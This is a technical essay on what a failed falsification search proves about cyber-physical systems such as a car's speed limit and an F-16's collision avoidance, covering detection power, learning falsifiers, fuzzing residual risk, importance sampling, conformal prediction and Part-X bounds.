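A search has a null result when it uses up its budget without finding a counterexample. A null result lowers the probability of a violation more when the search has higher detection power, which is the probability that it finds a counterexample if one exists. Engineers can calculate the detection power of uniform random search for any given volume of falsifying inputs, but they can't do this for a learning agent because its episodes depend on one another. They can estimate the agent's detection power by running it on systems with known violations, but the estimate is probably too high for the violations that remain in a well-tested system.

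### How a null result changes the odds

If the falsifier raises no false alarms, a null result multiplies the odds of a violation by 1 − detection power. These odds are the probability that a violation exists divided by the probability that none does. The result follows from Bayes' rule, because a system with a violation gives a null result with probability 1 − detection power, while a system without a violation always gives a null result.

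Suppose an engineer initially thinks a violation is as likely as not, so the odds are 1. If a search with a detection power of 0.8 finds nothing, the odds fall to 0.2 and the probability of a violation falls to 17%. With a detection power of 0.2, the odds fall only to 0.8 and the probability to 44%. The table shows the probability of a violation after a failed search for other starting probabilities.

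| Probability of a violation before the search | Power 0.2 | Power 0.5 | Power 0.8 | Power 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% | 1% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 64% | 8% |

A system can pass a search with high detection power and still probably contain a violation, if violations were very likely to begin with. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) gives an example with 10,000 programs, of which 200 have no faults. Each of the other 9,800 has a 95% chance of failing a series of tests. About 490 faulty programs pass anyway, along with all 200 correct ones, so a program that passes has only a 29% chance of being correct. A classical statistician would report "95% confidence" that it is correct, but that figure doesn't depend on how common correct programs are. Bertolino and Strigini note that it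 would be the same for a program by notorious incompetents and one by the best company in the field.

### Three claims about AT1

People may conclude any of three things from a search that finds no violation, and each conclusion needs different evidence. The last column applies them to AT1, the car's speed limit.

| Claim | Evidence needed | AT1 |
|---|---|---|
| No violation exists | A proof, or at least a null result from a search with high detection power | False |
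| Violations fill little of the input space | Independent tests drawn evenly from the input space | Probably true |
| Violations are rare in use | Independent tests drawn from the operating distribution | Unknown |

In the competition's fixed input format, random search found no violation of AT1 in 15,000 tests. If a fraction p of the input space violated AT1, the probability that all 15,000 tests would miss it is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0002, so we can be 95% confident that violations fill less than about 0.02% of the input space. In general, if N independent tests find no violation, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/N.

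Yet AT1 does have violations, and GLLMPro found one on its first simulation every time. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the violating inputs can fill far less than 0.02% of the space. If they filled one part in 100 million, as in the earlier example where eight inputs all had to be near the end of their range, 15,000 random tests would have a 0.015% chance of finding a violation. Finding none would lower the probability that one exists from 50% to 49.996%.

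The bound on volume also doesn't limit how often the car breaks the requirement in use, because drivers hold full throttle far more often than random search does. Conversely, a requirement could have a large falsifying volume but almost never fail on the road if it fails only when full throttle and full brake are applied together, which the competition allows but drivers rarely do.

A null result also applies only to signals that the input format can produce. Khandait and colleagues report that ARIsTEO never found a violation of the first-gear requirement AT51 when it used a format its developers had chosen, but always found one when it used the fixed format.

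### An agent that settles in a safe region

The calculation for AT1 works because every random test has the same probability p of causing a violation, whatever the earlier tests found. A learning agent changes its policy in response to earlier episodes, so its episodes are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. Let hᵢ be the probability that episode i finds a violation, given that all earlier ones failed. The detection power over N episodes is then

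1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_N).

For random search, every hᵢ equals p, but an agent's hᵢ may rise or fall during training and can be close to zero even when p is large.

For example, suppose a cart starts at position 0 on a straight track, and at each of five steps the agent pushes it one metre left or right. The cart must stay between −4.5 and 2.5 metres, and its robustness at each moment is its distance to the nearer limit. A buffer on the right stops the cart at 2 metres, so it can never reach the right-hand limit. The only way to violate the requirement is to push left all five times, which is one of 32 possible sequences, so the falsifying volume is 3.1%.

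The reward instead leads the agent to push the cart to the right. The right-hand limit is closer at the start, so a push to the right lowers the robustness from 2.5 to 1.5, while a push to the left raises it to 3.5. With the reward that Akazaki and colleagues used in 2018, five pushes to the right return −2.35, slightly more than the −2.41 for the violating sequence. Training therefore favours the policy that holds the cart against the buffer, which keeps it half a metre from the right-hand limit and prevents a violation there.

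Suppose the agent pushes at random for five episodes and then settles on pushing right. It has a 15% chance of finding the violation in those five episodes. If it then stops exploring, its detection power stays at 15% however long it runs. If it instead picks a random direction at one step in ten, it pushes left at 5% of steps, and the chance of five left pushes in a row in an episode is one in 3.2 million. Another 1,500 episodes would raise its detection power by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

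An engineer who applied the formula for random search to 1,500 episodes without a violation would conclude, with 95% confidence, that the falsifying volume is below 0.2%. The true volume is about 16 times that, large enough for random search to find the violation after 32 tests on average. The engineer's bound would be wrong in about 85% of searches, although a 95% bound should be wrong in at most 5%. By Bayes' rule, the agent's failure to find a violation lowers the probability that one exists only from 50% to 46%.

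Freezing the policy before counting episodes makes them independent, but the resulting bound applies only to how often that policy causes a violation, which is the wrong quantity. The trained agent in this example almost never causes one. If the simulator and policy are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, every episode is identical, so a thousand episodes provide no more evidence than one.

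An engineer can at least use the agent's log to see where it hasn't looked. In *A Robustness-Based Confidence Measure for Hybrid System Falsification*, Takisaka, Zhang and colleagues calculate a confidence score from the inputs that a failed search tested. The score depends on how much of the input space the search explored and how thoroughly it examined areas of low robustness. For the cart, such a score should reflect how rarely the agent tried the left side of the track. The researchers propose the measure partly to help engineers decide whether to run more simulations. An engineer who wanted to read the score as the probability that no violation exists would also have to assume that the untested inputs behave much like the tested ones nearby.

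### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and makes small changes to them to create new tests. Like a learning agent, it chooses tests based on earlier results. If a fuzzing campaign has found no errors, the residual risk is the probability that the next test would reveal one.

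The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* estimates this risk with the Good–Turing method. The tester counts the parts of the code that exactly one test has reached and divides by the number of tests. With 20 such parts after 10,000 tests, the next test has about a 0.2% chance of reaching new code. Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* treats this chance as an upper bound on the residual risk.

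The estimate assumes that the way tests are generated doesn't change. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that such estimators substantially understate the risk for greybox fuzzers. An engineer who used them to decide when to stop might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. This happens because a greybox fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries, so its chance of finding a particular error rises over time. The paper calls this effect adaptive bias and proposes two new classes of estimator to deal with it. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) also allows for adaptive bias when predicting how quickly a longer campaign would reach new code.

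These methods are hard to use with a learning falsifier for two reasons. Residual risk concerns the next test by the same fuzzer, so it can be tiny even when violations are common, as with the settled agent and the cart. The bound also assumes that an undiscovered error is in code that no test has reached, but a car that peaks at 120.2 probably runs the same code as one that peaks at 119.6. An engineer could count combinations of speed, gear and engine speed instead of parts of the code, but the result would depend on how finely they divided those values.

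### Finding faults and estimating reliability

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes between debug testing and operational testing. Falsifiers are tools for debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can remove their causes. In operational testing, testers draw inputs with the probabilities they have in real use and see whether failures appear.

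They accept that the method most likely to detect a failure may give the tester the most confidence when it detects nothing, which agrees with the Bayesian calculation. But they hold that debug testing gives no defensible estimate of the finished software's reliability, because its inputs don't reflect real use.

A method that is good at finding failures can leave software less reliable than testing on randomly drawn trips would. Suppose a car has one violation that occurs on one trip in a million and another that occurs on one trip in 10,000. If an agent always finds the rarer violation but never the other, the car will still fail on one trip in 10,000 after engineers fix what the agent found. If the engineers instead simulated 20,000 trips drawn from the operating distribution, they would have an 86% chance of finding the more common violation. They would probably miss the rarer one, but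 it causes only a hundredth as many failures. Frankl and colleagues also found cases in which debug testing, which aims to find failures, produces the more reliable program, so neither method is always better.

Even with operational tests, the conclusion depends on what the engineer believed beforehand. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this dependence. The engineer states only a belief they can defend, such as "there is at least a 50% chance that no violation exists", and the calculation uses the least favourable assumption about everything else.

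A formula from Bertolino and Strigini shows how this works. Let P be the prior probability that there is no violation, and let q be the probability that a single test causes a violation if the system has one. After T tests without a violation, the average probability that the next test causes one is

q(1 − q)ᵀ(1 − P) / (P + (1 − q)ᵀ(1 − P)).

If q is large, the tests would almost certainly have revealed the violation, and if q is tiny, the violation rarely matters. The worst case is in between, where q is slightly above 1/T. With 15,000 independent tests, the average is at most about one in 54,000 if P is 50% and about one in 14,000 if P is 10%, whatever the value of q. These figures limit the average failure rate in use if the tests follow the operating distribution, but only the average falsifying volume if the tests are uniform, as for AT1.

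The same approach provides no reassurance that the system is free of violations. The least favourable assumption is that any violation is so small that the tests had practically no chance of finding it, so the probability that none exists stays at 50%. To raise that probability, the engineer needs evidence that the tests had at least some minimum probability of finding a violation if one existed.

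### Does a null result suggest correctness?

Akazaki and colleagues say that an unsuccessful search suggests correctness "to some extent", and Ramezani and colleagues similarly say that falsification increases confidence in a system. Bayes' rule supports both views. If a search has any chance of finding a violation when one exists, then finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists.

Pedrielli and colleagues treat it as an open question what an engineer can conclude when a search finds no violation, including whether the system is even "likely safe". They explain that falsifiers are fast because they choose their samples cleverly, but this also makes a null result hard to interpret. In their view, the question must be answered before engineers can use falsification in assurance procedures. Someone approving an aircraft needs to know how much a null result changes the probability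 that it is safe.

In the 2018 experiments, the effect of a null result would have depended heavily on the requirement, even for one agent on one car model. The DDQN agent violated a speed limit in every run but the first-gear requirement in only 10% of runs. Suppose the probability of a violation was 50% before the search. If the agent's detection power on the first-gear requirement was 10%, a null result would have lowered that probability only to 47%. On the speed limit, 20 successes in 20 runs imply a detection power of at least 86% with 95% confidence, so a null result would have lowered the probability to at most about 12%. An engineer testing a new requirement doesn't know in advance which of these two it resembles.

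### Estimating detection power with planted faults

Engineers can measure how often a search finds violations that they have put into the system themselves.

1. Build a set of faulty versions of the system, each with a different fault of a kind that the real system might have.
2. Confirm that each version can violate the requirement, using an input from another source.
3. Train the agent from scratch on each version, with the same settings and budget as in the real search.
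4. Count the versions in which the agent finds a violation, using the same violation detector as in the real search.

If the agent finds violations in 18 of 20 versions with planted faults, its estimated detection power is 90%, with a 95% lower limit of 72%. Finding no violation in the real system would then lower the probability that one exists from 50% to between 9% and 22%, if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Running the agent 20 times on one faulty version measures its detection power for that fault only, so it is not a substitute for testing 20 versions.

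A search can find only the violations its detector registers. Bertolino and Strigini account for the detector in their definition of testability, the probability that a test reveals a fault in a faulty program. If a search misses most of the collisions that occur in its tests, as the random baseline did in the self-driving experiment, a null result would be much weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of tests.

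An easier variant changes the requirement instead of the system. For AT1, an engineer could lower the speed limit to a value the car is known to exceed, then raise it in steps and measure the detection power at each step. This shows how quickly detection power falls as violations get rarer. But it tests only one kind of violation, in which the car goes slightly too fast.

### Why planted faults may be easier to find

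Planted faults are usually simple changes to one or a few statements in the code. Bertolino and Strigini think these plausibly represent real faults in small procedures but not in large, mature systems, where many failures come from mismatches between modules or from one module interfering with another's data. Faults can also mask each other, so two together cause fewer failures than either would alone.

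The second step of the procedure also favours faults that are easy to find. A version counts only if someone has an input that makes it violate the requirement, which excludes violations that nobody knows how to cause. Restoring real faults that engineers have fixed makes the test more realistic but has the same bias, because someone had to find those faults first.

Debugging removes the easiest faults first. If an agent quickly finds three violations, engineers fix them, and the next search finds nothing, the early success is weak evidence that the agent would have found a fourth. For this reason, Bertolino and Strigini expect testability to fall as debugging proceeds. They also require testing to start again after every change, because a fix may fail or introduce a new fault, so only searches made after the last change count towards the null result.

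Repeating a search helps less than its average detection power suggests. Suppose half of all possible violations are easy to find, with a detection power of 95%, and half are hard, with 5%. The average detection power is then 50%. If the probability of a violation is 50% before the search, one null result lowers it to 33%. A second null result lowers it only to 31%, because the violations the first search misses are mostly hard ones. It would fall to 20% if the two searches missed violations independently. A different kind of search may help more than a repeat, since GLLMPro succeeds on AT1 where random search fails, and random search is more reliable than GLLMPro on CC5.

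### Estimates from benchmarks

The yearly competition gives a limited estimate of detection power. CRLFal found a violation in 158 of its 160 attempts (99%), and random search found one in 136 of 160 (85%) on the same 16 requirements. With a detection power of 99%, a null result from CRLFal would lower the probability of a violation from 50% to 1%. But the 16 requirements concern only two models, and each has a violation that at least one tool can find, so the success rates don't account for violations that every tool misses.

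Generated benchmarks reduce dependence on a few familiar models. FalBenchGen takes an STL formula and produces a system to test against it. Kundu and colleagues used five of these systems and describe each as an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes sequences, trained on artificial data designed for one safety property. The competition includes five such systems, SB1 to SB5. Each takes one or two inputs between 0 and 1 that can change at most once every six seconds during a 24-second run, so a test consists of only four or eight numbers.

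These systems can be hard to falsify despite their small size. SB1 requires one output to stay below 20, which is as simple as AT1, but no tool that reported results violated it in more than three of ten attempts. On SB5, one approach failed in all ten attempts and another succeeded in all ten. The competition has no CRLFal results for any of the five, so it doesn't show whether CRLFal's 99% success rate would hold on systems of this kind.

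No tool that reported results found a violation of SB2. This would be evidence of low detection power if SB2 were known to have a violation. But a trained network only approximates its training data, so it may not reproduce a violation in that data. Before using such a system to measure detection power, an engineer needs an input that violates the requirement. Using only systems with a known violating input again excludes the violations that are hardest to find.

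## Attaching a probability bound to the search

A failed search by a learning agent doesn't bound how often the system fails, because each episode depends on the earlier ones. Engineers can get a bound by running a separate batch of independent tests. This requires almost no assumptions, but showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million simulations. Other methods are meant to give more information from fewer simulations by making assumptions about where the failures are. Part-X reported bounds of this kind in the 2026 competition, and most of the bounds that random search can check are wrong.

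### Independent tests after the search

When the search is over, the engineer chooses a distribution over inputs, a number of tests n and a violation detector, and then draws n new inputs independently from it. The tests from the search don't count towards the bound. If k of the new tests violate the requirement, the 95% upper bound is the largest failure probability at which k or fewer violations would have at least a 5% chance. With no violations, this is about 3/n, the same formula as for random search.

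| Violations in the batch | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to show a rate below one in a million | Time at one second per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million | 35 days |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million | 55 days |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million | 73 days |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million | 122 days |

A system that only just meets the target will usually fail this check. If the true violation rate is one in two million, three million tests have a 22% chance of producing no violations. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

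Estimating the failure rate takes even more simulations than bounding it. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measures the difficulty by dividing the variance of a single test's result by the square of the failure probability p. For plain random tests this ratio is about 1/p, so estimating a rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 100 million simulations.

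If the batch contains a violation and engineers fix its cause, they need a new batch. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a controller on a set of scenarios and check it on newly drawn ones. If the check finds a violation, they add that scenario to the training set, train again and check on a new batch. When a check finds none, they can state with a chosen confidence that the probability of a violation is below a chosen limit.

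Repeating the check gives an unsafe system more chances to pass. If engineers test ten successive versions that are all slightly above the limit, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Using 99.5% confidence for each check keeps that chance below 5%, but each batch then needs 5.3 million tests instead of 3 million.

The number of tests doesn't depend on the dimension of the input space, so a 40-dimensional system needs no more tests than a 3-dimensional one. The input distribution matters much more, because the tests bound the failure rate in use only if their inputs are drawn from the operating distribution. If the engineer's model of that distribution is wrong, the bound can be too low. But if no input is more than c times as likely in reality as in the model, the true failure rate is at most c times the bound.

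Like any null result, the bound covers only signals that the input format can produce. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi, 2017) gives an example in which the output copies the input. To violate the requirement, the signal must stay below 0.2 until time 0.51 and above 0.8 from time 0.55. A signal made of ten equal segments can change only at multiples of 0.1, so it can never violate the requirement. A million tests in that format would give a correct bound of three in a million, even though a finer format would allow violations.

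### Surrogate models with conformal prediction

Engineers may also want to know where a system comes close to failing. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) trains a surrogate model, an approximation that takes little compute to run and predicts robustness from the input. It then applies conformal prediction, which uses the surrogate's past errors to compute a range for its next error.

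1. Draw inputs independently from the chosen distribution and simulate them.
2. Fit the surrogate to half of the results.
3. Predict the robustness of the other half and sort the r absolute errors from smallest to largest.
4. Let d be the error at position (r + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the tolerated chance of a miss.

The robustness of a new input from the same distribution is then within d of its prediction with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any system and any surrogate, since a poor surrogate only makes d larger. If the lowest prediction in a region exceeds d, Fan and colleagues label the region safe, meaning at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs drawn there should satisfy the requirement.

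With 100 simulations and ε = 5%, there are 50 errors and d is the 49th smallest. The 95% coverage is an average over all the batches the engineer might have drawn. If the errors have a continuous distribution, the range covers less than 95% of new inputs in about 28% of batches, and less than 91% in about 5% of batches.

A safe label can therefore be wrong. A region in which 10% of inputs violate the requirement can get the label only if at most one of the 50 held-out tests is a violation, which happens 3.4% of the time. The risk is small for one region, but the algorithm may label hundreds. The coverage also doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input, so every full-throttle input could be among the 5% that the range misses.

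The method doesn't reduce the number of simulations needed to rule out rare failures. Step 4 needs at least 1/ε − 1 errors, which is 19 for ε = 5% and 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer errors the range is infinite, although Fan and colleagues write that the method can potentially give the required guarantee with any number of samples, because fewer samples only widen the range. For their blood-glucose model, Simglucose, they list ten simulations per region at 95%. Splitting these in half leaves five errors, but step 4 requires the sixth smallest, so the range is infinite.

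The number of dimensions matters when the algorithm has to split a region that is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. Dividing the region in two along every dimension produces four parts in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten and over a trillion in 40. On a car-on-a-hill problem with only two parameters, three ways of splitting ended with between 364 and 481 regions. At 100 simulations per region, even the method with the fewest regions needed at least 36,400 simulations.

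For the F-16's collision avoidance, Fan and colleagues report 3.9% of the input space as safe and 96.1% as unsafe. The inputs that falsify the safety requirement may fill far less than 96.1% of the space, because the algorithm marks a region that is too small to split as unsafe if it contains a single counterexample.

As with the separate batch, the coverage holds only for the distribution the engineer sampled. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists later work on systems whose inputs follow a different distribution once deployed.

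### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, nearly all independent tests pass and provide little information. Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution, called the proposal, that makes failures more common, and then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability density p(x) in operation and q(x) under the proposal, a failed test counts as w(x) = p(x)/q(x) failures. The estimated failure probability after N tests is

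P̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ)ℓ(xᵢ),

where ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure that can occur in operation. Its variance is

(E[w(x)ℓ(x)] − P²) / N,

where P is the true failure probability and E is the average over the operating distribution. The variance is low when failures have small weights, meaning that the proposal produces them much more often than operation does. A perfect proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in operation. Every weight would then equal P, and one test would give the exact answer. But to construct this proposal, the engineer would already have to know every failure.

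#### Missing one kind of failure

Suppose a car fails on ten trips in a million, one because of skidding and nine because of a sensor fault. A proposal trained only on skids produces a skid in half of its tests and a sensor fault in one test in a billion. After 10,000 tests, the engineer has seen about 5,000 skids, each with a weight of two millionths. The estimated failure rate is one in a million trips, with a standard error of 1%, but the true rate is ten times as high.

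The estimator is still correct on average because about one batch in 100,000 contains a sensor failure, whose weight of 9,000 raises the estimate to 0.9. In every other batch, the estimate is too low, and the data contain no sign of the error. Arief and colleagues warn that general-purpose methods applied to black-box systems can underestimate the failure rate in this way without standard checks detecting it.

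A defensive mixture limits the damage. For each test, the engineer draws from the learned proposal with probability α and from the operating distribution otherwise, and calculates the weight from the mixture of the two. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to derive a bound that holds with confidence 1 − β for any number of tests:

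P ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

Here V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The bound is valid even if the learned proposal misses some failures. With α = 0.5 and 10,000 tests in the car example, the last term alone is 0.0017 at 95% confidence, so the engineer would report a valid but far too cautious upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.7 in a thousand.

Because of the same term, certifying that failures are rare takes many tests. At 95% confidence the term is at least 8.6/N, compared with a bound of 3/N for a plain batch with no failures. Certifying a failure probability of one in a million therefore takes at least 8.6 million tests with this bound and three million without importance sampling. Without a further assumption, even a sharper formula would need at least three million, because the learned proposal may miss a kind of failure. Only the tests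 from the operating distribution can find such a failure, and it is as rare there as in a plain batch.

Importance sampling is more useful when failures are common enough to measure and the engineer wants a precise figure. Dietrich and colleagues tested a car that has to brake behind another, with a true failure probability of about 0.00845. The gap between their bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of tests, compared with 1/√N for plain sampling. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the learned failure region missed some of the failures, and the gain was small. After a million tests, the importance sampling bound was 0.0138 and the plain sampling bound was 0.0143, against a true value of about 0.0137.

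#### Using a learning agent as the proposal

A trained agent can serve as the proposal if its training has stopped and it chooses actions at random with known probabilities. At each step, the engineer divides the probability that the chosen action occurs in operation by its probability under the agent's policy. Multiplying these ratios over all steps gives p/q for the episode. A deterministic policy such as CRLFal's needs added randomness, because it never produces most of the inputs that occur in operation.

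The weights can vary much more when there are many inputs, even though the formula for the estimate doesn't contain the dimension. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the proposal shifts each mean by half a standard deviation, the average squared weight is 2.1 for three inputs and about 22,000 for 40. The estimate then becomes very noisy unless nearly all of these shifts make failures more likely. Driving scenarios can have hundreds of inputs. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses four random numbers per surrounding vehicle at every time step, which makes 400 for two vehicles over 50 steps.

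#### How researchers learned better proposals

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. This probability is the value function of an adversary that gets a reward of 1 for each failure. The fully trained agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures from earlier in its training. After 300,000 episodes of training, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

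They compared the predictor with random testing by how many episodes each needed to find a failure. The table gives medians over five agents.

| System | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The predictor learned from episodes that the developers had already run to train the agent. An outside tester without those records would have to generate similar data, which could take more simulations than the predictor saves.

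To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues draw starting conditions from the operating distribution and keep each with a probability that rises with its predicted chance of failure. If outcomes involve chance, the sampling distribution that minimizes the estimate's variance is proportional to the operating density times the square root of the true failure probability. An inaccurate predictor doesn't bias the estimate if its predictions never get too close to zero, but it can make the variance very large. The predictor learns from earlier versions of the agent, so the approach also depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways. A falsifier could similarly learn from older builds of a controller, but those would not reveal a fault introduced by the latest change.

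To avoid undetected underestimates, Arief and colleagues aimed for an upper bound on the failure probability. Their method first trains a neural network to enclose all failures in a region, which may also include some safe inputs. It then finds the region's dominating points, which for normally distributed inputs are the most likely points in each part of the region that the proposal must cover. Importance sampling around all of these points estimates the probability of the region, which is at least as large as the failure probability. If the network is a weak classifier, the region includes too many safe inputs, so the bound is loose but still correct.

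The classifier is guaranteed to include every failure only if the failures are orthogonally monotone. Roughly, this means that changing any input further in its dangerous direction can't turn a failure into a safe run. AT1 probably meets this condition, but AT6b doesn't, because more throttle can turn a violation into a safe run by pushing the engine speed above 3,000.

Feng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the same problem in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Their agents control the vehicles around a self-driving car. Nearly all moments in ordinary traffic are uneventful, so an agent trained on complete drives gets very little useful feedback. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful states from the training data and connects the critical ones directly. During tests, the surrounding vehicles follow normal traffic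 behaviour except at critical moments. The steps with normal behaviour each contribute a factor of 1 to the weight, which keeps its variance down even on long drives. Feng and colleagues report that their method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving does.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) continues this work. It defines the crash rate as the probability that a scenario drawn from naturalistic driving ends in a crash, so the estimate can only be as accurate as the model of how people drive.

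*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) shows how much judgement goes into that model. The simulated traffic may behave realistically most of the time but produce the wrong number of dangerous events, because driving records contain so few. The method therefore adjusts the frequency of human errors to match crash statistics, assuming that doubling an error's frequency doubles the crashes it causes. If that assumption is wrong, running more simulations won't correct the crash rate.

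Recent work on sampling failures has focused more on finding different kinds of failure than on probability bounds. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trains generative models to produce collisions and measures how many of the simulations end in one, how closely the generated failures match the common types, and how much variety they cover. A sampler that produced only skids would do well on the first measure but badly on variety. However, measuring variety requires a reference set of failures, and if that set contains no sensor faults, the measure won't show whether the sampler misses them.

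*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two such methods to a commercial self-driving truck: adaptive stress testing, which searches for likely failures, and a diffusion model trained to generate them. Both found failures where plain random testing found none. The study then uses principal component analysis to look for patterns of disturbance that many failures share. These patterns can help engineers fix several failures at once, but they only summarise failures the samplers have already found.

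### How Part-X estimates the falsifying volume

Part-X makes stronger assumptions than a defensive mixture does. It estimates robustness at untested inputs with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a predicted value and an uncertainty for every input. Silvetti and colleagues had already used such a model to calculate the probability that an untested input violates a requirement, and to choose the next test accordingly. Part-X works as follows with the settings that Khandait and colleagues list for the competition.

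1. Treat the whole input space as one region and run 20 tests spread evenly over it.
2. Fit a Gaussian process and use it to choose 20 more tests where robustness is likely to be low.
3. At thousands of random points, calculate the range of plausible robustness values from the model, without running the simulator.
4. Classify the region as satisfying if all the ranges are above zero, violating if they are all below zero, and undecided otherwise.
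5. Cut each undecided region in half along a randomly chosen dimension and repeat the process on both halves.
6. Divide 50 further tests among the regions already classified, giving more to those where the model predicts more violations, and reopen a region if the new results contradict its label.

The search stops after 2,000 tests, or earlier if every region is classified or too small to cut. Part-X then estimates the falsifying volume by adding up the parts of the input space where the models predict a violation.

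Pedrielli and colleagues prove a theorem about the volume that Part-X wrongly labels as satisfying. They assume that robustness is bounded and that the input space divides into pieces on which it is smooth. The settings that control how quickly each Gaussian process varies must be known, though in practice Part-X has to estimate them from the tests. The initial model must also pass a check against held-out data. The wrongly labelled volume is then below a chosen tolerance with a probability of at least a product of factors 1 − δ, with one or more factors per region. For a region with n tests,

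δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n,

where p is the probability of a violation under the region's model and α is the permitted error level.

This guarantee is very weak at the competition's budget. With 40 tests in a region and α = 5%, δ is at least 0.28. Fifty such regions use all 2,000 tests, and the product of their factors is below one in ten million. Even with ten regions of 200 tests each, the probability that the theorem guarantees is at most 47%.

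Pedrielli and colleagues calculate Part-X's 95% intervals from the spread of the estimates over repeated runs, not from this theorem. The competition's intervals probably come from its ten runs in the same way. Such an interval shows how closely the runs agree, but they can all make the same error. On Himmelblau's function, a two-dimensional test function, Part-X estimated the area where the function is below zero as 17.65, with a standard error of less than 0.0001. Random sampling with 150,000 points gave 17.03, with a standard error of about 0.1.

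The model can be very useful on low-dimensional physical problems. Pedrielli and colleagues tested the F-16's collision avoidance from different starting altitudes, using three angles as inputs and 50 runs of up to 5,000 tests each. At 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated the falsifying volume as 0.0687%, close to the 0.0679% estimated by random sampling. At 2,338 feet, where violations are much rarer, Part-X found a violation in 35 of the 50 runs, compared with 15 for random search.

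At 2,350 feet neither method found a violation, and Part-X gave an upper bound of 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ on the falsifying volume. A binomial bound from 250,000 independent tests would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 250 times as high. Part-X gets the lower figure by using how far the aircraft stayed above the ground, which was always at least 11 feet. Its model assumes that altitude doesn't change abruptly between tested inputs. The lower figure is reasonable if that assumption is true, but the tests alone don't prove the assumption.

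In higher dimensions, Part-X depends even more on its models. With 2,000 tests and 40 for each undecided region, it can analyse at most about 50 regions. If the regions are equal in size, each is the result of five or six cuts. A chasing-cars input has 40 dimensions, so most regions still span the full range of nearly all of them. The engineer would also have to reweight the estimated volume by the operating distribution to get a failure rate in use.

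### Checking Part-X against random search

The competition's random search results provide an independent check on Part-X. On AT52, for example, random search averaged 74 simulations, which implies a falsifying volume of about 1.3%. The table compares the two methods in the fixed input format. Brackets show 95% intervals calculated from the random search results.

| Requirement | Volume from random search | Part-X's 95% interval | Part-X runs that found a violation |
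|---|---|---|---|
| AT52 | 1.3% (0.6–2.3%) | 0 to 0 | 10 of 10 |
| CCx | 0.07% (0.03–0.16%) | 0 to 0 | 10 of 10 |
| CC4 | Below 0.02% | 0 to 0 | 0 of 10 |
| AT54 | 2.1% (1.0–3.6%) | 0 to 7.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Magnet, standard tolerance (NN) | 0.36% (0.17–0.62%) | 0 to 13.6% | 10 of 10 |
| AT51 | 4.9% (2.3–8.3%) | 22 to 59% | 10 of 10 |
| AT6b | 0.21% (0.10–0.36%) | 3.4 to 19.7% | 10 of 10 |
| CC1 | 6.1% (2.9–10.4%) | 28 to 89% | 10 of 10 |

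On AT52, Part-X found a violation in every run but estimated the falsifying volume as zero. On CC4, it found no violations and again estimated zero, although CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight of ten attempts. The true volume for CC4 may be tiny, which would make the numerical error small, but a result of "0 to 0" does not mean that no violation exists.

Most of the errors are in the other direction. Excluding the engine model, where the organisers couldn't confirm Part-X's counterexamples, random search succeeded in all ten attempts on 14 requirements. On 11 of these, Part-X's interval doesn't overlap with the one from random search. Part-X's interval is too low on AT52 and too high on the other ten.

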